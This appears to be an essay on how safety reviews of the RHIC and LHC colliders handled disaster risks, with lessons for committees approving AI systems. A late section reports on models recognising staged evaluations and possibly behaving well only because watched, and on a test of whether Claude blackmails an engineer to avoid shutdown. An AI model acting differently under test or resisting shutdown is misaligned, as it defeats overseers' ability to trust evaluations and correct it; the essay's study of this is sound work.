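RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light to recreate the matter that existed just after the Big Bang. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that it would make black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it could not. But he added that RHIC might make "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter rich in particles called strange quarks. He mentioned the worry that a strangelet might convert all the matter around it, and called that outcome "not plausible", but journalists were more interested in the worry than in his dismissal of it.

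The same month, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to examine the possible disasters: Robert Jaffe of MIT, who chaired the panel; Wit Busza, also of MIT; Jack Sandweiss of Yale; and Wilczek himself. In early August, about eight weeks before the panel finished, Jaffe described Marburger's dilemma to a student newspaper. As Johnson quotes him, a director who ignores "an absurd safety question" looks careless, but one who appoints a panel makes the question look serious.

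In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), the panel dismissed the danger of black holes because gravity between particles in RHIC would be vastly weaker than the nuclear force. It also considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. For this it relied on a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who estimated that cosmic rays, the fast particles that cross space, had already produced about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11.

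Strangelets took up most of the panel's effort. For one to destroy the Earth, four things would all have to be true:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star.
2. Lumps small enough for a collider to make can survive long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter.
3. Collisions like those at RHIC can produce such a lump.
4. The most stable form of strange matter has a negative electric charge.

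The charge matters because atomic nuclei are positive. A negative strangelet would attract a nearby nucleus and absorb part of it. This would briefly make the strangelet positive, but it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. The panel knew of nothing that would stop this growth before the strangelet consumed all the matter it could reach. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and behave like an odd but harmless atom.

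Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Nobody had ever found strange matter, and theory suggested that small lumps of it, called strangelets, would fall apart. Collisions are also unlikely to make strangelets, because the debris is about ten times too hot for them to hold together. Extrapolating from results at an earlier accelerator, the panel estimated that even a harmless, positively charged strangelet of moderate size would appear about once in 10^43 collisions. A negatively charged one would be rarer still, because it needs more strange quarks.

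### What the Moon could prove

To avoid relying only on theory, the panel looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei such as iron, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its soil contains iron.

The panel estimated that if RHIC were just dangerous enough to produce, on average, one killer strangelet in its planned ten years, then at the same rate per collision, cosmic rays would have left about 10,000 on the Moon. To get this number, it counted iron nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy and allowed for most of the strangelets breaking up before they came to rest. Any one of the 10,000 would have destroyed the Moon. Since the Moon still exists, the true rate must be at least roughly 10,000 times lower, so the chance of a disaster at RHIC is at most about 1 in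 10,000.

This figure is an upper bound, the highest risk consistent with the evidence if the assumptions are right. The actual risk could be far lower, or zero. The bound also depended heavily on which collisions the panel accepted as comparable to gold hitting gold. The table gives the bounds Kent derived from the first version of the report and from its later revision.

| Collisions on the Moon taken as equivalent to RHIC's | Highest risk over ten years, first version | Revised version |
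|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at a lower energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, at a lower energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The last row most closely resembles RHIC, but such collisions are too rare on the Moon for its survival to prove anything. The panel preferred the first row because it believed that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was nearly as good a heavy nucleus as gold. These judgements were reasonable, but they relied on the same uncertain physics that the argument from the Moon was supposed to avoid.

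Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, studied the question at about the same time. They noticed a gap in the Moon argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up in the soil, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest. So they looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. The physicists put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million over RHIC's ten years.

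This argument had a gap too, which Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged in their revision. A strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before it reached a star. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) calculated that this would happen for any lifetime between about a millionth of a second and a million years. Kent wrote the paper as a devil's advocate and stressed that its objections did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

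### A "comfortable margin of error"

The panel reported in September 1999 that well-established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and it saw no reason to delay RHIC. It also wrote that the limits in the second and third rows of the table left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those limits was a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent suspected that this reflected "some surprising confusion", since nobody would try to reassure the public with such a number. The CERN physicists had made a related mistake. Their upper limit on the risk works out at 1 in 500 million per year, and they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a machine that ran for that long at that risk would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Johnson compares this to calling a house safe for a hundred years when it stands on a plain that floods about once a century.

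After Kent's criticism, the panel revised its report in 2000. It improved the calculation by a factor of ten, removed the reassuring description and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. It now relied on the theoretical arguments, which it considered sufficient on their own. Kent thought this might be defensible, but pointed out that the public had heard a different argument. He also worked out how much smaller an acceptable risk would have to be.

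Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version of the report, and knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report. By 2016, according to Johnson, RHIC had run well past its planned ten years, was producing many times more collisions than its original design allowed and had begun using copper and uranium, all without a new safety assessment.

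The panel had misinterpreted the numbers, but the physicists' theoretical reasons for confidence still held, and RHIC was very probably safe under either version of the argument. But by calling the margin comfortable, the panel had judged the risk acceptable as well as estimating it. An outsider caught the error because the report was public, which the Los Alamos analysis had not been. However, nobody was responsible for checking whether the approval was still justified after the argument behind it changed.

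### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The LHC is far more powerful than RHIC. It was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts, about seven times the energy of its nearest rival at the time. The LHC's safety argument changed several times in nine years, as Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017).

During the RHIC controversy in 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no particle collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, already under construction, might make one. Their idea depends on space having extra dimensions too small to notice. Gravity would seem weak because it leaks into those dimensions, but it would be strong at very short distances. The LHC might bring particles close enough together for a tiny black hole to form.

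CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, set up a safety group of six physicists, five of them from outside the laboratory. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), the group accepted that the LHC might make black holes. It considered them harmless because, in Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes lose energy by emitting radiation, and these would evaporate almost at once. Most physicists believed in Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

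In 2007 CERN appointed a second group, this time with four of its own physicists and one from Moscow. Its members published *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Ellis and colleagues still expected any black hole to evaporate through Hawking radiation before it reached the walls of the detector, but they added an argument from astrophysics that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. Johnson's claim that CERN had by then stopped relying on Hawking radiation is therefore a little too strong.

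The group faced the same difference in speed that had weakened the Moon argument. Any black holes that cosmic rays make when they hit the Earth might move fast enough to pass straight through it, whereas one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival therefore does not by itself show that the LHC is safe. Any black holes with an electric charge, however, would stop inside the Earth despite their speed, and after billions of years of cosmic rays it would contain vast numbers of them. Because the Earth has survived, the remaining concern was black holes that are both stable and neutral.

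For these the group relied on *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), by Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also a member of the group. They calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. If there are seven or more dimensions of space and time, it would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. If there are only five or six, it could grow faster, but then cosmic rays would also have made such black holes in white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Astronomers can see white dwarfs old enough that these black holes would already have destroyed them.

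The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that this did not exclude every possibility. Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points in the days before the machine was due to start. Opponents also sued in several countries. Cartlidge reports that by early 2010 no court had ruled on whether the LHC was safe. Most of the cases that were over had ended because of jurisdiction.

### The physicists' defence

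CERN's physicists regarded the cosmic-ray argument as conclusive, and it is a good one. A cosmic ray hitting something at rest needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match an LHC collision. Ellis and colleagues multiplied the measured rate of such cosmic rays by the Earth's surface area and age, and found that more than 3 × 10^22 of them had hit the planet. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

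The argument is attractive because it does not depend on knowing what the collisions might produce, so it covers even dangers that no theorist has thought of, as long as they would also have shown up in nature. Its weakness is that the natural collisions have to match the artificial ones in every respect that matters. For RHIC, the doubts were about the type of nucleus and the speed of the products. For the LHC, the main doubt was about speed, which the white dwarf evidence directly addressed.

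A committee on AI would have no such evidence, because frontier models have no natural counterpart that has existed for billions of years and whose effects we can inspect. Experience with weaker models is the nearest substitute, but a more capable model may differ from them in ways that determine whether it is safe.

CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, told Cartlidge that the 2008 report had been peer reviewed and that the council of CERN's member states had to endorse all the laboratory's operations. CERN's scientific policy committee, made up of outside scientists, also endorsed the report. In the RHIC case, the Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson called the strangelet question "a fair concern" but judged that the two safety papers had answered it decisively. These endorsements carry some weight, particularly Glashow and Wilson's, because the two had taken the danger seriously.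 But their article appeared before Kent's criticism, and they did not stop the panel's misreading of its own numbers from reaching the public.

Critics see the changing arguments as a sign that the physicists had settled on the answer and kept looking for new reasons. The physicists can reply that researchers found a weakness in each argument, published it, and built a better one, as scientists should. Giddings is the best example. In 2001 he was one of the theorists who argued that the LHC might make black holes, a claim that embarrassed the laboratories and that someone intent on protecting the LHC would be unlikely to publish. Seven years later he helped produce the strongest evidence that such black holes would be harmless.

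This is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it is less reassuring about the verdicts of 1999 and 2003. Each group expressed great confidence, and within a few years other physicists had undermined part of its reasoning. Later arguments supported the same conclusion, but the groups could not have known that they would. A committee that has to rule on a fixed date must rely on the arguments it has, and these reviews suggest that it should expect some of them to fail.

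### What survival can prove

RHIC and the LHC have both run for many years without destroying the Earth, but this is only weak evidence that the panels judged the risks correctly. If the first atomic bomb test, RHIC and the LHC had each carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world, which almost anyone would consider reckless, people would still have had a 99.7% chance of surviving all three. Survival is evidence against very high risks, but it does not show whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or zero. Every approval on record is also one that people survived, because nobody would be left to study an approval that had ended the world.

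In some versions of the theory, a strangelet would also take years or decades to do visible damage. That would weaken a defense of RHIC's upgrades that Johnson reports from two Brookhaven physicists, who argued partly that collisions so far had caused "no issue".

A better way to judge the panels is to check their claims about things people can observe safely. Jaffe's panel argued that RHIC was a poor place to make any strangelets, even harmless ones. Cartlidge reports that RHIC had produced none after a decade of operation. That supports the panel's theory much more directly than the Earth's survival does. An AI committee could test itself by writing down what it expects a system to do in ordinary use and checking later.

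The reviewers in these cases refused nothing, so the cases cannot show how often such reviewers wrongly refuse. The mistakes in the RHIC papers show that eminent physicists could publish elementary errors about probability when writing about the end of the world for a large audience. They do not show that RHIC was dangerous.

### "A foregone conclusion"

In 2010 Cartlidge asked John Ellis, a CERN theorist and a member of the 2008 group, whether the safety reviews were just a curiosity. "Correct," Ellis said. "There is no scientific motivation for these reviews." He called them "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid.

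Johnson takes this as apparent confirmation that the research was never detached. The context allows a milder reading. Ellis had just explained that each new speculation about a disaster failed because of the cosmic-ray argument, so he may have meant that the evidence had settled the matter long before. Even so, people who are certain of the answer are not the best people to look for a mistake, and Jaffe had spoken in much the same way before his own panel reported. Johnson also relates in *The Black Hole Case* that Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who thought the danger from RHIC was tiny, was still troubled by colleagues who seemed to him more concerned with public relations than with objectivity.

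The LHC's engineering shows that careful people can miss a simple mistake. In 2007 one of its magnet units burst during a test because of a design fault. Pier Oddone, the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built it, said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces". According to Johnson, four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the fault. If each review had had an independent 70% chance of finding it, all four would have missed it less than 1% of the time. So either the reviews were much weaker than that or the reviewers overlooked the fault for the same reasons. In September 2008, soon after the start-up, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 more magnet units.

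Magnets are not black holes, and a fault in one does not make the cosmic-ray argument any weaker.

Timing made it harder for the collider reviews to conclude that there was a danger. Ellis and colleagues completed their report in June 2008, when the LHC was nearly finished and had cost billions of euros. The report was published on 5 September, five days before the planned switch-on, according to *LHC switch-on fears are completely unfounded* (2008). Finding a danger at that point would have meant abandoning the largest machine in the world. Kent told Cartlidge that independent experts should assess an experiment before anyone builds it.

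Physicists have since shown that this is possible. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) examines a proposed machine about seven times as powerful as the LHC. It works out which theories would let a black hole grow dangerously within the lifetime of the Solar System, and what white dwarfs and neutron stars imply about each theory. The collider was still a proposal, so if the result had been bad, its supporters would have lost a plan rather than a finished machine.

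## How small a risk is small enough, and the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Reviewers face less pressure if they assess a machine before it is built, but they still need a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Kent complained in 2003 that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how unlikely a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. The scientists the laboratories consulted had relied on their personal sense of what was safe.

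### Counting expected deaths

Kent converts a probability into expected deaths by multiplying it by the number of people the catastrophe would kill. With about six billion people alive at the time, the CERN physicists' upper limit on the risk from RHIC, 2 in 100 million over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit in the Brookhaven panel's revised report, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. The true risk may be lower, but if a committee would refuse an experiment known to carry a risk equal to the limit, the limit alone cannot justify approving the one under review.

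Alvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called this multiplication "absurd". He argued that by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, and that Americans ignore a similar yearly risk of being killed by a shark. Kent replies by imagining that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 people. He thinks it clear that no government would have authorised it, and guesses that most people would set the limit at ten deaths or fewer.

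Kent needs two standard assumptions to compare a gamble with deaths that are certain. People normally regard a gamble as at least as bad as a sure loss of the same average size, and a thousand deaths are at least a thousand times as bad as one. Together these imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Anyone who would accept the gamble but not the deaths has to reject one of the assumptions.

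Kent then looks for a risk limit consistent with existing rules. Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million per year. The group most exposed to such a site typically has between a few and a few hundred people, and Kent assumes an accident that kills about five. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill roughly a billion times as many, so the limit should be a billion times lower, at about 10^-15 per year.

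Counting future generations would lower the limit further. If the population stays at ten billion, each person lives for a century, and the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, extinction today would prevent about 10^17 lives. Counting those lives as much as present ones lowers the limit to 10^-22 per year. Kent admits that this step is controversial, since it is unclear who is harmed when people never come to exist.

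His figures can be used to check whether a society's risk standards are consistent, and a society could fix an inconsistency by changing either standard. Someone who finds 10^-15 ridiculous could conclude that the radiation rules are too strict.

### When a looser limit makes sense

Kent concedes that a limit of 10^-15 may be too strict if the benefits are large. A physics experiment might contribute to an unforeseen discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that may be small but is not obviously much smaller than 10^-15.

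The benefits of an AI system could be more direct. In an invented example, a system would save 100,000 lives by bringing medical treatments forward. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 80,000. That is more than ten billion times Kent's yearly limit. But if the committee also counts the 10^17 future lives, the break-even chance falls by a factor of about ten million, to one in a trillion.

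A fixed limit could also lead the committee to the wrong decision if a careless rival would build the system instead. Approving a system with a 0.5% risk, which is far too high by Kent's standard, might then be safer than refusing it and facing a higher risk from the rival. But the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk of refusal.

Some policymakers at CERN and Brookhaven discussed another comparison, the "asteroid test". An asteroid big enough to threaten humanity with extinction hits the Earth perhaps once in a billion years or somewhat more often, so the test treats an artificial risk below one in a billion per year as acceptable. Kent disagrees, and argues that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

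The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues more generally that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they treat many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid missing a real one.

Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten the species. A one in ten million risk of killing all eight billion people still means 800 expected deaths. Kent would scale the limit down for the number of people at risk, which gives about 2 × 10^-15 if a crash kills 150. The two figures are compatible because Price's is only an upper limit, but they would lead to very different verdicts.

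A familiar objection to this reasoning is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could stop any project by alleging a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price answers that decision-makers have to consider the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the objection is irrelevant to AI at present because the probabilities experts suggest are far from tiny. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the whole subject, but it doesn't help a committee whose applicant has submitted a long and competent argument that the risk from one particular system is one in a billion.

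### The argument may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a committee should not adopt one in a billion as its own estimate of the risk just because a safety argument arrives at that number. The number is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake.

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. There are two ways for the catastrophe to happen. Either the argument is sound and the very unlikely event occurs anyway, which has probability P(X|A)P(A), or the argument is flawed and the catastrophe occurs, which has probability P(X|not A)P(not A). Exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so the total is the sum:

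P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the developer claims a risk of 10^-9. The committee finds the argument very solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the committee thinks disaster unlikely and puts that at 1 in 1,000 too. The sum is then

(10^-9 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10^-6

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the developer claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined the calculation and claimed a risk of 10^-12, the total would hardly change.

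Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall any further, while it can rise a great deal. For a claimed risk of 10%, adjusting for this doubt would make little difference.

### Are the last two numbers guesses?

There is some evidence for the chance of a flaw, although the obvious objection to the committee's two figures of 1 in 1,000 is that it made them up. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them.

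Johnson uses such figures to suggest a chance of error between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for the LHC's safety assessment. That is probably too high for errors that matter, because most of the 11% were slips in rounding or copying, which rarely reverse a conclusion. But longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. The CERN physicists' argument about RHIC had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

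Nobody has comparable statistics for P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The table shows how much the overall risk depends on this chance when the developer claims a risk of one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk if a flaw means a 1 in a million chance of disaster | If it means 1 in 1,000 | If it means 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
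| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The results differ by a factor of almost a million, so the objection is right that a committee cannot determine the risk from the formula. But the results are close to the developer's figure only towards the top of the 1 in a million column. To believe that figure, the committee needs a separate reason to think that disaster would be extremely unlikely even if the main argument failed.

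Ord and colleagues use the formula in reverse for this purpose. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and 6.5 billion people were alive, the second half of the formula had to be less than 1.5 × 10^-7. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A committee can therefore use the formula to find which claim the developer still has to defend.

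The best defence against a flawed safety argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 paper on black holes for not relying on evaporation alone. Kent warned that the safety arguments for the RHIC collider were not independent, because one mistake in the physics could have damaged both the theoretical case and the limits based on cosmic rays.

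Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that committees should take safety reports at face value, a claimed risk of 10^-9 would still rise to about 10^-7.

Their reasoning makes Kent's limit of 10^-15 very hard to use. If the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a committee would have to be sure that the probability of disaster was below 10^-12 even if the argument failed, and it is hard to imagine evidence for that. Ord and colleagues point out that this does not prohibit trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe how a falling pencil would destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. People can describe how a frontier AI system might cause a disaster, so the risks of running it and not running it do not cancel out,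 and a limit of 10^-15 would in practice ban such systems.

### Fifty systems

A committee would also give many verdicts. If it reviewed 50 dangerous systems and had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each, the chance of at least one wrongful approval would be 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. To keep that chance down to 1%, the committee would need an error rate of no more than about 1 in 5,000 per system.

The calculation assumes that all 50 systems are dangerous. If only five were, the chance of a wrongful approval would be about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the committee judged all the systems with the same defective test, it might get every verdict right or approve every dangerous system. And a wrongful approval does not always end in catastrophe.

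Risk builds up even if the committee never makes a mistake. If the committee accepts risks of up to 1 in 1,000 and approves 50 systems at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. Few people who would accept 1 in 1,000 once would accept 1 in 20 over a few years. A committee could avoid this by setting a total risk for, say, a decade and subtracting the risk of each system it approves. But developers would then have an incentive to apply early, before others used up the total.

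### Building and attacking a safety case

To compare a system's risk with any threshold, the committee needs an argument from the developer, called a safety case. It starts with one main claim, such as "using this model inside the company for six months carries less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. For a frontier model, the developer might argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that monitoring would stop it if it tried, and that it has no tendency to try.

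A critic can look for a danger that the safety argument omits, evidence that does not support the claim it is cited for, or several claims that depend on the same assumption. Ord and colleagues divide the mistakes that can make an argument unsound into those of theory, model and calculation. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it wrongly to the case, or the sums may be incorrect. Lord Kelvin, for example, estimated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong by a factor of about a hundred because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat inside the Earth.

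For an AI system, checking the calculations might mean rescoring the tests, which an outsider can do in a few days. It is harder to judge whether the tests resemble real use, and harder still to know whether current ideas about how models learn will hold for a more capable one. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "blue" team make an objective assessment, that a "red" team of devil's advocates try to demonstrate a danger, and that the two teams criticise each other's work over several rounds.

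Hastings-Woodhouse, like Bengio and colleagues, puts the burden of proof on the developer. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows why it matters who bears that burden. As Price tells it, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that cold could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials responded with scorn. Seven astronauts died. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

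Applicants can also influence the verdict by choosing how to word the question. After the trouble over RHIC's numbers, Johnson relates, CERN avoided giving probabilities for the LHC. Its chief science officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. The two physicists behind the white dwarf argument wrote that there was no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety group, relying on them, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the laboratory's scientific policy committee then called the group's report "proof". The physicists' motive was understandable, since the public easily mistakes an upper limit for an estimate, but a committee can't compare "no conceivable danger" with a threshold. It would do better to write its own questions, asking for the probability of catastrophe, the chance that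 the argument is flawed, and what would happen if it were.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and concluded that careful work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

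The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. But Haddon-Cave found it "riddled with errors" and wrote that it "missed the key dangers". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the work came to document the aircraft's safety instead of analysing it. The contractor, BAE Systems, left some hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified" and did not tell its customer, according to the summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

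Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists problems that Haddon-Cave found in a significant proportion of the Ministry of Defence's safety cases, not just the Nimrod's. They include excessive length and a tendency to start from the desired answer. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned against "paper safety" and proposed calling safety cases "Risk Cases", which would at least remind the people writing them what to look for.

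Making the developer prove safety is therefore not enough. It gives the developer a reason to write the safety case as an advocate, and a committee that only checks whether the document is complete may approve a thorough safety case that addresses the wrong dangers. The Nimrod safety case could also draw on 30 years of flights, while one for a new AI model can draw on a few months of tests, which the model may recognise as tests.

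### When a model recognises the test

Developers test models in staged situations. In one, Anthropic tests whether its model Claude resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also comes across compromising information about the engineer. If Claude does not, Anthropic can cite the result in the safety case as evidence of good behaviour, but only if Claude would act the same way in a real situation.

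Models sometimes state in their written reasoning that they suspect a test. To look for suspicions they do not state, Anthropic's researchers examined the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained one copy of Claude to describe those numbers in English and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description, and rewarded descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction. In some cases, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but the descriptions called the scenario "constructed".

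Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for two other evaluations. One tested whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. The descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The method can invent details, so any single description may be wrong, but the low figure for real use suggests that it does not report suspicion regardless of the input.

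A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Some of the evidence that models do behave differently dates from 2025, when Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

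The findings for a newer model are more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes transcripts in which the model seemed to recognise an evaluation, did not mention it and behaved well. In others, it seemed to think the situation was fake and the testers wanted to see whether it would refuse a request, but it complied anyway. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose them because they looked concerning, so they do not show how often this happens. The company did not consider them signs of significant misalignment. It also checked 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities and generally saw no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

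Suppose a model goes through 1,000 staged situations without doing anything harmful. If those situations were a fair sample of real use, the committee could be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful acts was below about 3 in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million the same way, the developer would need about three million situations without a harmful act. Now suppose the model recognised that 160 of the 1,000 situations were staged, and behaved well in them only for that reason. The other 840 would still support a limit of about 3.6 in 1,000, which is only slightly higher.

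The 160 are unlikely to be a random selection. A request to fix a spreadsheet looks ordinary, while a scenario in which an engineer leaves blackmail material where the model will find it looks like a test. The committee would therefore lose evidence mainly about the situations in which a model could do the most harm. The same weakness could affect several parts of a safety case, because developers use staged tests to show what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether their monitoring would catch it.

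In the September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain because of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but a committee that accepts only risks below 1 in 100,000 could not tell from either description whether the model's risk was low enough.

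## Who sits on the committee, and who appoints and pays them

The people best able to judge a safety case usually helped to build the system, receive money from its developer or know people with those ties. Johnson describes how close such ties were at CERN, which has claimed that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. He calls the other half an extended network of friends and acquaintances. He also cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who found particle physicists so close-knit that those who do not know each other well want to become better acquainted. Anyone looking for a particle physicist outside this circle might not find one.

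Four of the five members of the LHC's second safety group worked for CERN, which runs the collider. Steven Giddings, who co-wrote the paper on black holes and white dwarfs, did not work for CERN, but while writing it he expected to take up a visiting post there. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, was also outside CERN, and he once put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million. John Ellis of CERN then contacted him and, as Ellis told colleagues, "extracted from him a statement" that Rees had never made an estimate and saw no risk. Ellis may only have been correcting a loose remark, but a scientist who wants to stay on good terms with colleagues has a reason to agree to such a request.

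Institutions also judge their own projects leniently. Johnson points out that US regulators often step in when a private activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. Yet a Department of Energy laboratory started RHIC after its own panel had described an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk as comfortable. The actual risk may be lower than the upper limit, but it is hard to imagine a regulator accepting that limit from a private company.

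### Judging the reviewers instead of the science

Johnson's solution is meant for courts. A judge cannot check a calculation about black holes in extra dimensions, but can ask who made it and what they stood to lose. Johnson would have judges examine the culture and internal politics of the reviewers' organisation, and whether anyone's career depends on the answer. They would also look at the form of the argument, since a long one that depends on many choices between models and assumptions leaves far more room for bias than a short and simple one. By these criteria Johnson finds reasons to be sceptical of CERN's assessment, though he does not conclude that the LHC is dangerous.

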